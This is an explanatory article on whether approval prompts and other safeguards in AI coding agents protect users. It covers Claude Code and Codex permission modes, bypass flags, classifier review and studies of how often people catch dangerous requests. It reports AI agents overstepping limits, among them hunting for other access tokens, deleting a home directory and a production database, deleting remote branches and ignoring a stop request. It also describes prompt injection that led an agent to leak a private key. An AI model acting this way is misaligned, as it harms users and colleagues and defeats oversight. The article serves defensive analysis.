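# Do AI agent safeguards protect anyone if users can switch them off?

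## How AI agents ask for permission and how users turn the asking off

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A plain chatbot only writes text, and a person decides what to do with it. Many agents work on software. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can run on a programmer's own computer, where they can reach the programmer's files and sometimes the employer's servers.

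A wrong command from an AI agent can delete work or publish a secret, so the makers of agents build in safeguards. The most familiar is the approval prompt, which lets the user allow or deny an action before the agent takes it. Most products also let users turn these prompts off. Critics call the prompts security theater, meaning that they make people feel safer without making them much safer, because people disable them or approve actions without reading. Defenders answer that the default settings, which apply unless a user changes them, still protect most people.

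### What can go wrong

Much of the harm that agents do is unintended. Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts the causes and illustrates them with cases adapted from the company's internal incident log. One cause is overreach, where an agent goes beyond what the user asked for. In one case, an agent ran into a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens, which might have belonged to a different job. An agent can also misjudge what an action affects, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. When a user at Anthropic told an agent to "cancel my job", the agent searched the jobs on a computing cluster and tried to delete the one with the closest name, which could have been a colleague's.

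An outsider can also manipulate an agent by planting instructions in the web pages, emails and files it reads as it works. This is usually called prompt injection. *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」*, an article in the Japanese trade publication @IT, retells a report from the security company Kaspersky in which an agent called OpenClaw read an email with hidden instructions and sent a private key to an outside party.

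@IT also describes two accidents that involved no attacker. In December 2025 a user asked Claude Code to tidy the packages in an old code repository, and the agent ran a deletion command that covered the user's whole home directory, including stored passwords. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, was building a product with an agent from the company Replit when the agent wiped his production database, destroying more than 1,200 records, although he had told it eleven times to change nothing. These are individual reports, so they don't show how often such accidents happen.

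Anthropic also lists a model pursuing its own goal as a cause. When auto mode was new, Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice.

### From the model's request to the action

The model at the center of an agent only produces text. To act, it writes a structured request, called a tool call, that names a tool and what to do with it. A typical request is to use the command line to run `npm install`, which downloads the code libraries a project needs. The program around the model, often called the harness, receives the request, runs the command and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. A long task can involve hundreds of these rounds.

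The harness checks permission after the model requests an action and before the action runs. Anthropic states that the Claude Code program, not the model, enforces the permission rules. An instruction typed into the conversation, as Lemkin's eleven were, influences what the model tries to do but doesn't change what the program allows.

Anthropic tells developers who build on its agent software that the harness checks each request in a fixed order. Early on, it checks for deny rules, which block certain classes of actions. It then applies the current permission mode, which may approve the request. If the mode doesn't settle the request, the harness looks for an allow rule, which lets a class of actions run without a prompt. If none of these checks settles the request, someone has to decide.

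If the user has written no rules and works in Manual mode, Claude Code's name for the setting with approval prompts, no check allows or blocks the request for `npm install`, so Claude Code asks the user to allow or deny it. If the user allows it, the command runs with the user's own access to the machine, unless something else restricts it.

### The safeguards

Products differ in how often they show approval prompts. When Anthropic introduced automated review in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code still asked by default before every file write and shell command (a shell is the program that runs typed commands). Codex edits files and runs routine commands within the current project without asking, and asks when it needs to go beyond that.

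Allow rules reduce the number of permission prompts. For example, a Claude Code user who is tired of approving the same test run can add the rule `Bash(npm test)`, which lets the agent run the project's tests in Bash, a common shell, without asking again. The rule covers little besides that command.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts the agent can reach. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the example of an agent that sorts photographs. The user lets its commands read and change the pictures folder but blocks the network, so they cannot upload anything. The operating system enforces these limits, so no one has to judge each command. However, the protection depends on the settings. By default, Codex commands can read files across much of the machine, because programming tools need files from many places. OpenAI acknowledges that this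 may let commands read files that contain access keys.

Automated review uses a second model, instead of the user, to allow or block actions. In Claude Code, where Anthropic calls it auto mode, most read-only actions and edits inside the project run without review, and a classifier checks most of the rest before they run. The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and the contents of files and web pages, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision and planted instructions cannot reach it directly. As Anthropic first described the design, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking, then reviews anything it flagged more slowly, with written reasoning. When an action is blocked, the agent is told why and tries another way.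 After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the approval prompts return. Codex has a similar feature, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes as a separate reviewer agent for requests to cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI separates the two roles because an agent optimized to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, but its reviewer, like Anthropic's, makes mistakes.

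### What a new user gets

Anthropic switched most paid plans from approval prompts to automated review in August 2026 and later extended the change to the rest. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, current versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. Scripted runs, where nobody is at the screen, start in Manual mode. By default, OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox and asks the user before acting outside it, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and the September 2026 permissions page in the Chinese edition of the manual, *权限*.

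| | Claude Code, interactive | Claude Code, scripted | Codex on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Most reads; edits inside the project | Reads inside the project; read-only commands | Reads; edits and routine commands inside the project |
| Needs a decision | Most other commands and network requests | Edits and most other actions | Internet access; edits outside the project |
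| Who decides | A classifier | Nobody: the program refuses unless someone approved the action in advance | The user |
| Sandbox | A separate setting | A separate setting | On, with network access off |
| Flag for bypass mode | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | The same | `--yolo` |

The starting settings differ for some users. Claude Code falls back to Manual mode when the chosen model does not support automated review, and it starts in that mode in organizations that use its configuration for American health-privacy law. Codex recommends read-only access in a folder without version control, which records earlier states of files and lets a programmer restore them.

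### How a prompt stops working

In bypass mode, the agent acts without approval prompts. Users also call it YOLO mode, which gave the Codex flag its name. That flag removes the sandbox along with the prompts. Codex also offers `--ask-for-approval never`, which turns off the prompts but keeps the sandbox, so two users who have both turned off the prompts may face very different risks. The first time a user starts an interactive Claude Code session with bypass mode enabled, a warning asks them to accept responsibility for what happens without permission checks. Once they accept, later sessions skip the warning. Even in bypass mode, Claude Code still prompts in a few cases, such as before a command that would delete the home directory.

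A broad allow rule can have nearly the same effect as turning prompts off, even though the session still looks like one with prompts. `Bash(*)` permits every shell command. `Bash(python*)` permits only commands that start with `python`, but a Python script can do almost anything a shell command can. Claude Code therefore suspends such rules when a session enters auto mode and restores them when it leaves.

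Many people create permission rules only by clicking "don't ask again" or its equivalent in a prompt. In Codex, OpenAI explains, a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action. Users grant these standing permissions in the middle of a task, based on the one command on the screen. In Claude Code's Manual mode, a prompt for a shell command may also let the user approve the command and switch the session to auto mode, where the classifier makes later decisions.

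Other users leave every setting alone but approve requests without reading them. The usual explanation is approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts. An administrator who checked the configuration would find the safeguard switched on, and the logs would not help much. Codex can record whether an approval came from the configuration or from the user, but a careful approval and a reflexive one produce the same entry. Counts of how many people use bypass mode or broad rules therefore miss these users.

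### Who holds the switch

On a personal computer, the user controls the permission setting. A Claude Code user can choose a permission mode at launch, save it as the default, or change it during a session with a keystroke. Bypass mode is available only in sessions that started with it enabled. In the ChatGPT desktop app, which shares Codex's permission system, a user must turn on automated review or full access in the settings before either appears in the menu.

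Company administrators can decide whether employees may turn off permission requests. Anthropic lets administrators set everyone's starting mode and forbid bypass mode or auto mode, through managed settings that override the user's own. OpenAI lets them restrict who or what may review approval requests, and its menu shows modes the organization has forbidden but doesn't let users select them. Employees under these rules can still approve requests without reading them.

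Both companies also try to prevent code repositories and the agent itself from turning off the safeguards. A repository can include its own settings file, and a malicious one might try to start the agent in bypass mode. Claude Code ignores that setting when it comes from a project's files and starts in Manual mode. The agent could also change its own permissions, since they are stored in files and it can edit files. Codex makes its project configuration folder read-only inside the default sandbox. In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier blocks by default any attempt to launch a second agent without approvals or a sandbox.

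### A worked example: "clean up old branches"

Programmers keep parallel versions of a project, called branches. Local branches are on one person's computer, and remote branches are on a server the whole team uses. A user at Anthropic asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local branches, and colleagues may still have needed the remote ones. The agent was pursuing the task it had been given, and no attacker was involved.

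In Manual mode, the command appears before it runs. A user who reads it can notice that it targets the server and reject it. A user on the fortieth prompt of the afternoon, having asked for a cleanup, sees a cleanup command and approves it. In bypass mode, or under a rule as broad as `Bash(*)`, the command deletes the branches without a prompt.

The default Codex sandbox would block the command to delete a remote branch, because it requires network access, and Codex would then ask the user for permission. But if a programmer has already allowed connections to that server so that the agent can upload code, that permission also covers deletions, because Codex's network rules are based on destination and uploads and deletions go to the same server.

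Anthropic designed auto mode to block this command because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. The classifier should allow it only if the user has named the remote branches. But in most of the cases Anthropic examined where the classifier wrongly allowed an action, it had recognized the danger and mistaken something the user said for permission. A phrase like "clean up" is easy to misread in this way.

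## What counts as real protection

A prompt that appears before an agent deletes a team's branches saves them only if the user says no. Anyone who calls that prompt security theater needs a standard for how much a safeguard has to achieve. The writer who coined the term has set that standard in more than one place.

### What Schneier meant by security theater

Popik's *Security Theater* traces the phrase "security theater" to *Beyond Fear*, a 2003 book by the security expert Bruce Schneier. Schneier applied it to measures that provide the feeling of security instead of the reality, and called them "palliative at best".

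Schneier (2007) later softened this view in *In Praise of Security Theater*, which described a maternity ward where every baby wore an ankle tag that set off an alarm at the door. Kidnappers had taken about 233 babies in the United States over 22 years, or roughly one in 375,000 births, while one infant in 145 died of other causes. Schneier concluded that the tags were there mainly to reassure mothers and were worth their low price. He wrote that security theater was usually a bad trade but could help people who felt less safe than they were.

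That concession may not apply to AI agents. Reassurance corrects a mistake only if people fear something more than they should. If programmers already trust an agent too much, a reassuring prompt makes them trust it even more. Schneier also listed lost concentration among the drawbacks of security theater, and approval prompts use up a good deal of concentration.

Schneier (2009), in *Beyond Security Theater*, defined security theater more strictly, as measures that make people feel more secure but do nothing to improve their security. One of his examples was the National Guard troops who stood in American airports with unloaded guns after the September 11 attacks. By this definition, a prompt that stopped one harmful action in a thousand would not be theater. Most people who use the word about agents mean, more loosely, that the prompts make users feel safer without making them *much* safer.

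Both versions require a false feeling of safety, so a prompt that everyone clicks through and nobody trusts is useless, but it isn't theater.

### Weak safeguards, boundaries and warnings

A weak safeguard can also give some real protection. Microsoft's published criteria for fixing security flaws in Windows distinguish security boundaries from "defense-in-depth" features. A security boundary separates programs and data that have different levels of trust. For example, one user of a computer must not be able to read another user's files without authorization. If someone finds a way across a boundary and the flaw is serious enough, Microsoft intends to fix it. Defense-in-depth features give some protection but have known limits, and Microsoft does not promise to fix ways around them. One of these features is User Account Control, the Windows prompt that asks for an administrator's consent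 before system-wide changes. It closely resembles an agent's approval prompt.

Several makers of agents acknowledge limits in their own controls. Cursor's *Agent Security*, part of the manual for a code editor with a built-in agent, calls the settings that decide which commands run unprompted "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". Docker, which makes software for isolating programs, says much the same of its agent's restricted mode and points users who want real isolation to a sandbox. Anthropic explains that what it calls the working directory boundary in Claude Code's Manual mode is a permission prompt, so it does not confine a shell command that the user has approved.

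Even a sandbox may not fully contain an agent. *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, from the manual for Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code, describes the editor's sandbox as an added layer of protection, not a standalone security boundary. For instance, the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files work outside the sandbox.

Under its Windows criteria, Microsoft does not count the separation between an administrator and the core of the operating system as a boundary, because administrators can disable a computer's security features. By the same reasoning, an approval prompt can't be a boundary against a user who can turn it off. It doesn't need to be one, because it exists to stop the agent. Whether the agent can disable or bypass the prompt matters more.

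A warning gives people information and leaves them to act on it. The University of Notre Dame's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide to workplace hazards, puts alarms in this group and ranks it below engineering controls such as interlocks, which can stop a machine when someone opens its guard. An approval prompt resembles both. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) sorts the ways people control agents and finds that only runtime approval pauses the agent for a human decision. The pause works like an interlock because the agent waits until someone answers, but the quality of the answer depends on the person's attention, as it does with a warning.

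### Four claims behind one accusation

People who call approval prompts theater may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one often does little to support the others.

They may mean that approval prompts do nothing even for people who keep them on. The newsletter Resilient Cyber takes this view, calling human approval "a formality" because Anthropic's data show that users approve the great majority of Claude Code's requests. But a high approval rate can't establish this, because a careful reader would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. Supporting the claim would require data on how many requests are harmful and how often users refuse them.

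Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, counted the overreach actions that either a participant or the permission system blocked. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which were overreach. Yan scripted the agent to attempt the same seven for everyone. Some participants decided whether to approve each action individually. Others first wrote standing rules such as "always ask before deleting", and the share of overreach blocked in their group was 20 percentage points lower. In that group, 148 overreach actions went through, and participants had personally approved 133 of them.

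Yan's participants handled simulated errands, and programmers at work may behave differently. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an October study of software practitioners, no earlier research had looked at how developers decide on individual requests from coding agents as they come up.

An approval prompt can't stop anything once a user turns it off, but other safeguards in the product may still protect that user. Testing the product with its prompts off would show whether any do. For example, Cursor's *Run Modes* lists a file-deletion protection that can require approval even when the chosen setting would let the command run.

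*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Of these, 80 involved auto-approval and 31 involved an uninformative prompt, typically one that showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. Some involved both. So agents damaged files both when prompts were off and when they were on. We can't tell from these reports how often prompts work, because a user who stops a bad command has no damage to report. We also can't tell how much riskier it is to turn prompts off without knowing how much work people did in each setting.

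A critic may instead mean that safeguards do little for users as a whole. Whether this is true depends on how much harm arises where the safeguard is on and how much of that harm it stops. The number of people who keep the default is only part of what is needed to estimate the first amount, and it doesn't help estimate the second.

The remaining claim is that safeguards create false confidence. To test it, researchers would have to compare what people think a safeguard stops with what it does stop. Experts can get this wrong too. Softpedia quotes Microsoft's Mark Russinovich on colleagues in security who believed that User Account Control came with guarantees and were disturbed to learn that it didn't. In a column quoted by Boing Boing (2008), Schneier argued that the feeling and the reality of security tend to converge when people notice the difference. A user who approves a command that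 wipes a folder will probably notice, but one who approves a command that quietly copies a password may never find out, and so will keep trusting the prompt.

Users can also have false confidence in a safeguard that works. If a prompt stops half of all harmful actions and users believe it stops nearly all of them, it gives them some protection, but they underestimate the remaining risk.

### A simple measure

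A safeguard's effect on users as a whole depends on H, the harm they could expect over some period without it, measured for example in hours of lost work. Three other quantities determine how much the safeguard reduces H.

- **c** is coverage, the share of H that arises where the safeguard is on. It counts harm, not people. If 80% of users keep their prompts on but the other 20% do the work that produces half the harm, c is 0.5.
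- **d** is the catch rate, the share of harmful actions meeting the safeguard that it stops.
- **b** is the extra risk that covered users take because they feel protected, as a proportion. If b is 0.2, they give the agent work that would cause 20% more harm if nothing stopped it.

The part of the harm outside the safeguard's reach, (1 − c)H, stays as it was. The covered part starts at cH, grows to cH(1 + b) if people take more risk, and then shrinks because the safeguard lets through only the fraction 1 − d. What remains is

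(1 − c)H + cH(1 + b)(1 − d).

Subtracting this from H and dividing by H gives the fraction by which expected harm falls:

**c[1 − (1 + b)(1 − d)]**

Suppose users would lose 100 hours without the safeguard, and c is 0.8, so 80 of those hours would be lost where it is on. If d is 0.5 and b is 0, the safeguard saves 40 of the 80 hours, and harm falls by 40%. If b is 0.2 instead, the 80 hours become 96. The safeguard stops half of them, so users lose 48 hours there and the same 20 elsewhere. The total is 68 hours, so harm falls by 32%.

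Extra risk-taking cancels the benefit when b equals d/(1 − d). With a catch rate of 0.5, users would have to double their risk. With a catch rate of 0.1, an increase of about 11% is enough, and anything beyond that leaves them worse off than with no safeguard. False confidence is therefore most dangerous with weak safeguards. How much extra risk people actually take is an empirical question.

The formula treats all harmful actions as equally harmful. If a safeguard catches small mistakes but misses disasters, d should be the share of harm it stops, which will be lower than the share of harmful actions. The formula also assumes that the agent doesn't find a way around a block. If the agent gets the same result another way, the action should not count as caught.

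The formula also doesn't set how small a reduction in harm has to be before "theater" is a fair word for a safeguard. The word would be odd for a safeguard that cut harm by 40%, but reasonable for one that cut harm by 1% while users felt well protected. For cases in between, critics and defenders have to say where they draw the line.

### Three hard cases

A safeguard that users can switch off can still protect them, as long as the agent can't switch it off. An approval prompt that only the user can turn off meets this condition. If the agent can edit the file that stores its own permissions, the safeguard may still prevent accidents, but it won't stop an agent that changes those permissions. Anthropic's case of an agent that met a login error and went looking for other access tokens suggests that some agents would try to get around such a safeguard.

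A smoke alarm with a removable battery does nothing in a home where someone has taken the battery out, and it may mislead a guest who sees it on the ceiling. It still works in other homes, so the removable battery lowers coverage (the share of the risk the alarm is on for) but not the catch rate (the share of fires it detects while on). If people take the battery out because the alarm goes off whenever they make toast, though, the alarm's sensitivity affects both. Assuming people take no extra risks, an alarm that catches 90% of fires but stays on for only 40% of the risk reduces harm by 36%. A less sensitive alarm that catches 50% of fires and stays on for 80% of the risk reduces it by 40%. Approval prompts for AI agents may have the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* concludes that excessive, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything, so asking more often can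 leave fewer people protected.

The hardest case is a prompt that the user never reads but that delays the agent long enough for someone to interrupt it. For example, the agent might ask to delete the old branches while the user is getting coffee, and a colleague walking past might see the list on the screen and object. The prompt would count toward the catch rate because it prevented the harm. The pause matters because an agent can work faster than people can react. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Her instruction did not force the agent to wait, whereas a prompt would have.

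In that case, though, the delay provides the protection and the request for approval adds nothing. A timer that held up risky commands for the same length of time might work equally well, and researchers could compare the two. The delay also disappears if a user at the keyboard approves by reflex within a second.

### What the measure leaves out

The formula adds up everyone's harm without recording who suffers it. Suppose users lose half of the 100 hours and their colleagues lose the other half. A safeguard that saves users 40 hours and colleagues none gets the same score as one that saves each group 20. Who is harmed matters when the user controls the off switch, because someone who turns prompts off may be accepting a risk on behalf of people who had no say. Yan's classification of agent tools does record whether an action affects only the user's own environment or also other people, money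 or the physical world.

The formula also doesn't account for whether the harm can be undone. A programmer who uses version control can often restore a deleted file in minutes. But according to the Visual Studio Code manual, stopping an agent or restoring its files does not reverse completed commands, network requests or changes to outside services. If the agent has sent a customer's records to a stranger, nobody can undo the disclosure. Counting such harms more heavily in H would help, but someone would first have to decide how to weigh a leaked medical record against hours of lost work.

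## The case that approval prompts are security theater

People rarely refuse an approval prompt, and critics infer that users can't be examining what they approve. Prompts that nobody examines stop little harm, so on this view, leaving them on mainly makes users feel safe.

Security companies and writers make this case most bluntly. The company grith uses "approval theatre" to mean a mechanism that looks like human oversight but lacks the substance. It argues that a prompt works only when the user can understand the request, judge whether it is safe and decide without time pressure, and that none of these conditions holds with coding agents. Resilient Cyber, the newsletter that calls human approval a formality, says Steve Wilson shares its view. Wilson heads a list of the top security risks of language models for OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. The newsletter argues that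 approving every action doesn't fit the way people work with autonomous systems, but it doesn't accuse users of carelessness.

### What an approval rate can show

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic published both figures in articles that presented automated review as a replacement for the prompts, and it didn't explain the increase. Users may have become less attentive, but the agent may also have made fewer requests worth refusing.

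Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. But suppose a user answers 1,000 prompts, one of them for a dangerous command, and approves 970. A perfect reviewer would refuse the dangerous command and 29 harmless ones that seemed unnecessary, while a useless reviewer would refuse 30 harmless commands and approve the dangerous one. The approval rate is 97% in both cases, so it doesn't show whether users catch dangerous commands.

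If dangerous requests outnumbered refusals, users must have approved some dangerous requests. Otherwise, they could have refused every one. For example, if 10% of requests were dangerous and users refused 3% of all requests, they could have stopped at most three in ten dangerous requests. Neither of Anthropic's articles gives the share of requests that are dangerous, so the 97% approval rate doesn't show that users approved any dangerous ones.

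Claude Code also asks users to approve plans, and they reject 39% of them, so they evidently don't approve everything they are shown. They reject only 3% of permission requests. Anthropic treats this difference as evidence that users scrutinize plans more closely, which may be true. But users would probably reject far more plans even if they read both equally carefully. A plan contains choices they can have opinions about, such as which code library to use, and they may reject a decent plan just to improve it. A request to run the project's tests gives them little to disagree with.

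Users do refuse some overreach. To test auto mode, Anthropic collected 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Some came from sessions where the employee had refused the action, and others were discovered only afterwards. Anthropic didn't say how many were of each kind, so the collection doesn't show how often users catch overreach.

### How testers answered a dangerous request

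To measure how often people catch dangerous requests, researchers have to show them requests already known to be dangerous. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the text on the screen had changed.

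Anthropic reported that the testers refused 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%), while automated review blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It also reported how often only one of the two stopped a command, and the remaining numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
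| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Someone who answers prompts as these testers did would add almost nothing to automated review. The classifier alone would have stopped 937 commands, and adding the testers would have raised that to 943.

Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but differences between testers may also have contributed, because those who click through quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, part of the drop may reflect which testers saw the prompt late rather than how tired they were.

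Early in the session, when testers had answered few prompts, they still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. That figure is stronger evidence against approval prompts than the decline is. Fatigue within the session can't explain those approvals, although some testers may have formed a habit of clicking through prompts in earlier work. Just showing fewer prompts would therefore fix only a small part of the problem.

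The experiment could have made people look less careful than they are, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose and had a task to finish. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes how such conditions distorted laboratory research on browser warnings. In one study, 57 people saw a warning while logging in to a bank's website. Overall, 53% continued past it, but only 36% did among those who used their own passwords instead of playing a role. In another study, more than 40% of participants said that the laboratory setting had led them to click through.

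The size of this distortion is hard to estimate, but the browser research offers a rough guide. In laboratory studies of one Firefox warning, between 20% and 45% of people heeded it. When Akhawe and Felt recorded responses to a similar warning in everyday browsing, 67% of people heeded it, about 1.5 to 3.4 times the laboratory rates. Applying the same correction to the 13.6% for Anthropic's testers would give somewhere between 20% and 46% in real work. That is a guess about a different kind of prompt, but it suggests that the artificial setting is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%.

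Other features could have made the testers look *more* careful, since they knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous. Real overreach often resembles the assigned task, as when an agent told to clean up old branches asks to delete some.

Anthropic also didn't report how often the testers refused harmless requests, which readers need to know to interpret the result. If they refused 13% of those, the same share as for dangerous commands, they weren't telling the two apart at all, whereas a rate of 1% would mean that a minority of them were reading closely. Anthropic's article also doesn't list the commands or describe the testers' programming experience. Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead, and it used the result to justify changing the product's default a week later. An independent group could repeat the experiment fairly cheaply.

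### People who refused most overreach

Yan's participants, who supervised an agent's simulated errands, did far better in the same month. The 34 people who approved or denied every action blocked 59.6% of the actions nobody had asked for and allowed 94.1% of those the task required. They were about ten times as likely to refuse an unrequested action as a required one, so they must have been reading the prompts.

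These results show that an approval rate is a poor measure of how well people catch overreach. This group approved only about 73% of requests because seven of the 18 actions were overreach. If the same people had supervised an agent that overreached once in a thousand actions, and had refused each kind of action at the same rate, they would have approved about 94% of its requests and still caught six in ten overreach actions. Anthropic reported a similar approval rate for Claude Code in March.

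Participants who wrote standing rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and 81.4% of their rules were "ask". When the agent then asked them about an overreach action, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on each action separately.

| Overreach action | Approved by people who decided on every action | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
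|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 | 31 of 31 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 | 19 of 31 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 | 19 of 31 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 | 17 of 29 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 | 15 of 23 |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 | 17 of 23 |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 7 of 34 | 15 of 31 |

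Part of this difference may come from which people saw the prompts. Ten of the 35 rule writers chose "never" for private data, so the people who cared most about their messages never saw a prompt about them. But this can't explain the travel insurance result, because 31 of the 35 saw that prompt and 19 approved it. Even if the other four had all refused, 54% of the group would have bought it, compared with 35% of those who decided on every action.

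The rule writers also answered fewer prompts, about 11 on average compared with 18. If the number of prompts wore people down, the rule writers should have been more careful. Perhaps fatigue takes more than 18 prompts to set in, or perhaps people who have told an agent to ask first feel that the rule has already done some of the checking. Yan didn't collect participants' reasons, so the study can't show whether either explanation is right.

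Before the simulated day began, Yan asked all participants which actions an assistant should never take on its own initiative. The rule writers later received 56 prompts requesting actions they had named, and they approved 24. They may have changed their minds after seeing the details, since a $12 charge looks different from spending in general.

### Why one group caught 14% and the other 60%

The number of prompts explains less of this gap than claims about fatigue suggest. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, while some of Anthropic's testers had seen more than 50. But Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in their sessions, when they had also seen few prompts.

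The wording of the prompts probably mattered more. Yan described each action in plain language, such as "Read your private messages", and showed the tool's technical name only to people who opened a further note, while Anthropic's testers saw a command. Commands take skill to read and can mislead even someone who looks at them. For example, the standard command for deleting a branch from a shared server begins with `git push`, which programmers type many times a day to upload work.

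The two groups also faced different kinds of harm. Anyone can judge an unwanted $25 charge or a stranger's access to their bank records, while a command that would damage a test machine wouldn't harm anything the tester owns. But the money and messages in Yan's study were also imaginary, and overreach there didn't always mean harm. For example, nearly everyone let the agent call the airport. Excluding that call, the group that decided on every action blocked 68% of the overreach.

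How participants understood their task may matter as much as any of this. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the agent acted, "like supervising a new assistant". More than a third of the requests they saw were overreach, so reading closely was often useful. Anthropic's testers had coding work to do, and the prompts interrupted it. A programmer using an agent is in much the same position as the testers, which is a reason to think Anthropic's result is the better guide to technical work, even if the true catch rate is somewhat higher than 13.6%.

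The amount of extra risk-taking that would cancel a prompt's benefit also depends on which figure is right. By the earlier formula, users would have to take about two and a half times their former risk if Yan's 59.6% is right, but only 16% more risk at the testers' 13.6%, and about 5% more at the 5% seen late in a session.

### What programmers say they do

Neither experiment observed programmers at their own work. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Larissa Salerno and four colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed a larger group, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose several answers, so the groups can overlap.

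These answers contradict the claim that nobody reads the prompts, but they probably make users look more careful than they are. Respondents came partly from professional contacts and online forums about AI agents, which attract people who care about the subject. People also tend to overstate their own diligence. Even if the 47.7% figure is accurate, the share of dangers caught could be much lower, because someone can read a prompt carefully and still miss the danger.

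In the survey, 33.6% of respondents admitted they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that reading each request defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third interviewee still read the requests but called it exhausting.

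Fatigue is only one reason for the decline. Some interviewees relaxed because the agent had behaved well, which may be sensible. Others relaxed inside a sandbox, where less could go wrong, and one approved requests without much thought when a deadline was close. Because people may click approve out of trust, haste or fatigue, the researchers warn against software that treats repeated approvals as a preference and stops prompting.

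Respondents also reported looking harder at some requests than others, with 76.6% naming requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges and 63.6% naming unexpected requests. One interviewee recalled an agent that asked to delete the computer's C drive, where Windows normally keeps its own files. That interviewee asks the agent to justify any deletion and prefers to do it by hand. If most programmers approve routine requests with little scrutiny and save their effort for the few that matter, a high approval rate would be a sign of good judgment.

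Anthropic's experiment is hard to reconcile with the survey, because its testers approved most of the commands that should have prompted a closer look. The two results could both be accurate, since the survey measured people's beliefs about themselves and the experiment tested different people. But where they conflict, observed behavior deserves more weight than self-description, even in an artificial setting.

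### Attention depends on how a product asks

Other software has asked people to make security decisions for decades, and critics of approval prompts often cite the results. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, for example, states that people click through more than 90% of browsers' SSL warnings without reading them. Browsers show these warnings when they can't verify a website's identity. The study cited for that number examined how professional security analysts view alarms, not how people respond to browser warnings.

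Akhawe and Felt collected records of how users responded to more than 25 million Firefox and Chrome warnings in May and June 2013. Users continued past 9% to 23% of the warnings about malicious software and phishing (fake sites that steal passwords). Nearly all of these warnings were correct, so the browsers turned people back from most of the dangerous sites they flagged. Users continued past 33% of SSL warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome, but these warnings often come from honest sites that are badly configured.

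For the same problem, Firefox's warning took three clicks to get past and Chrome's took one. By default, Firefox remembered the decision and didn't warn again for that site, while Chrome warned on every visit. Akhawe and Felt observed users of both browsers but didn't assign people to either, so they couldn't isolate the effect of any one difference. They did find signs that people pay less attention to warnings they see often. Google later redesigned Chrome's warning with visual cues that favored the safe choice, and the share of people who heeded it in everyday use rose from 37% to 62%.

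The evidence from phones is less encouraging. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the screen that, before installation, listed what an app would be able to do. Serge Egelman, a member of the team, reported in a talk that 17% of laboratory participants looked at the permissions during installation and 42% did not know they existed (Egelman, 2012). In an online survey, 17.5% claimed to look.

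An agent's approval prompt is more like the Android permission screen than a browser's malware warning. A browser shows that warning only when it has evidence of danger. The Android screen appeared during ordinary installations, and an agent set to ask about every command interrupts ordinary work. After hundreds of harmless requests, people learn that reading them is usually a waste of time. This supports the critics' low opinion of today's prompts, but it doesn't show that people will ignore any prompt regardless of its design.

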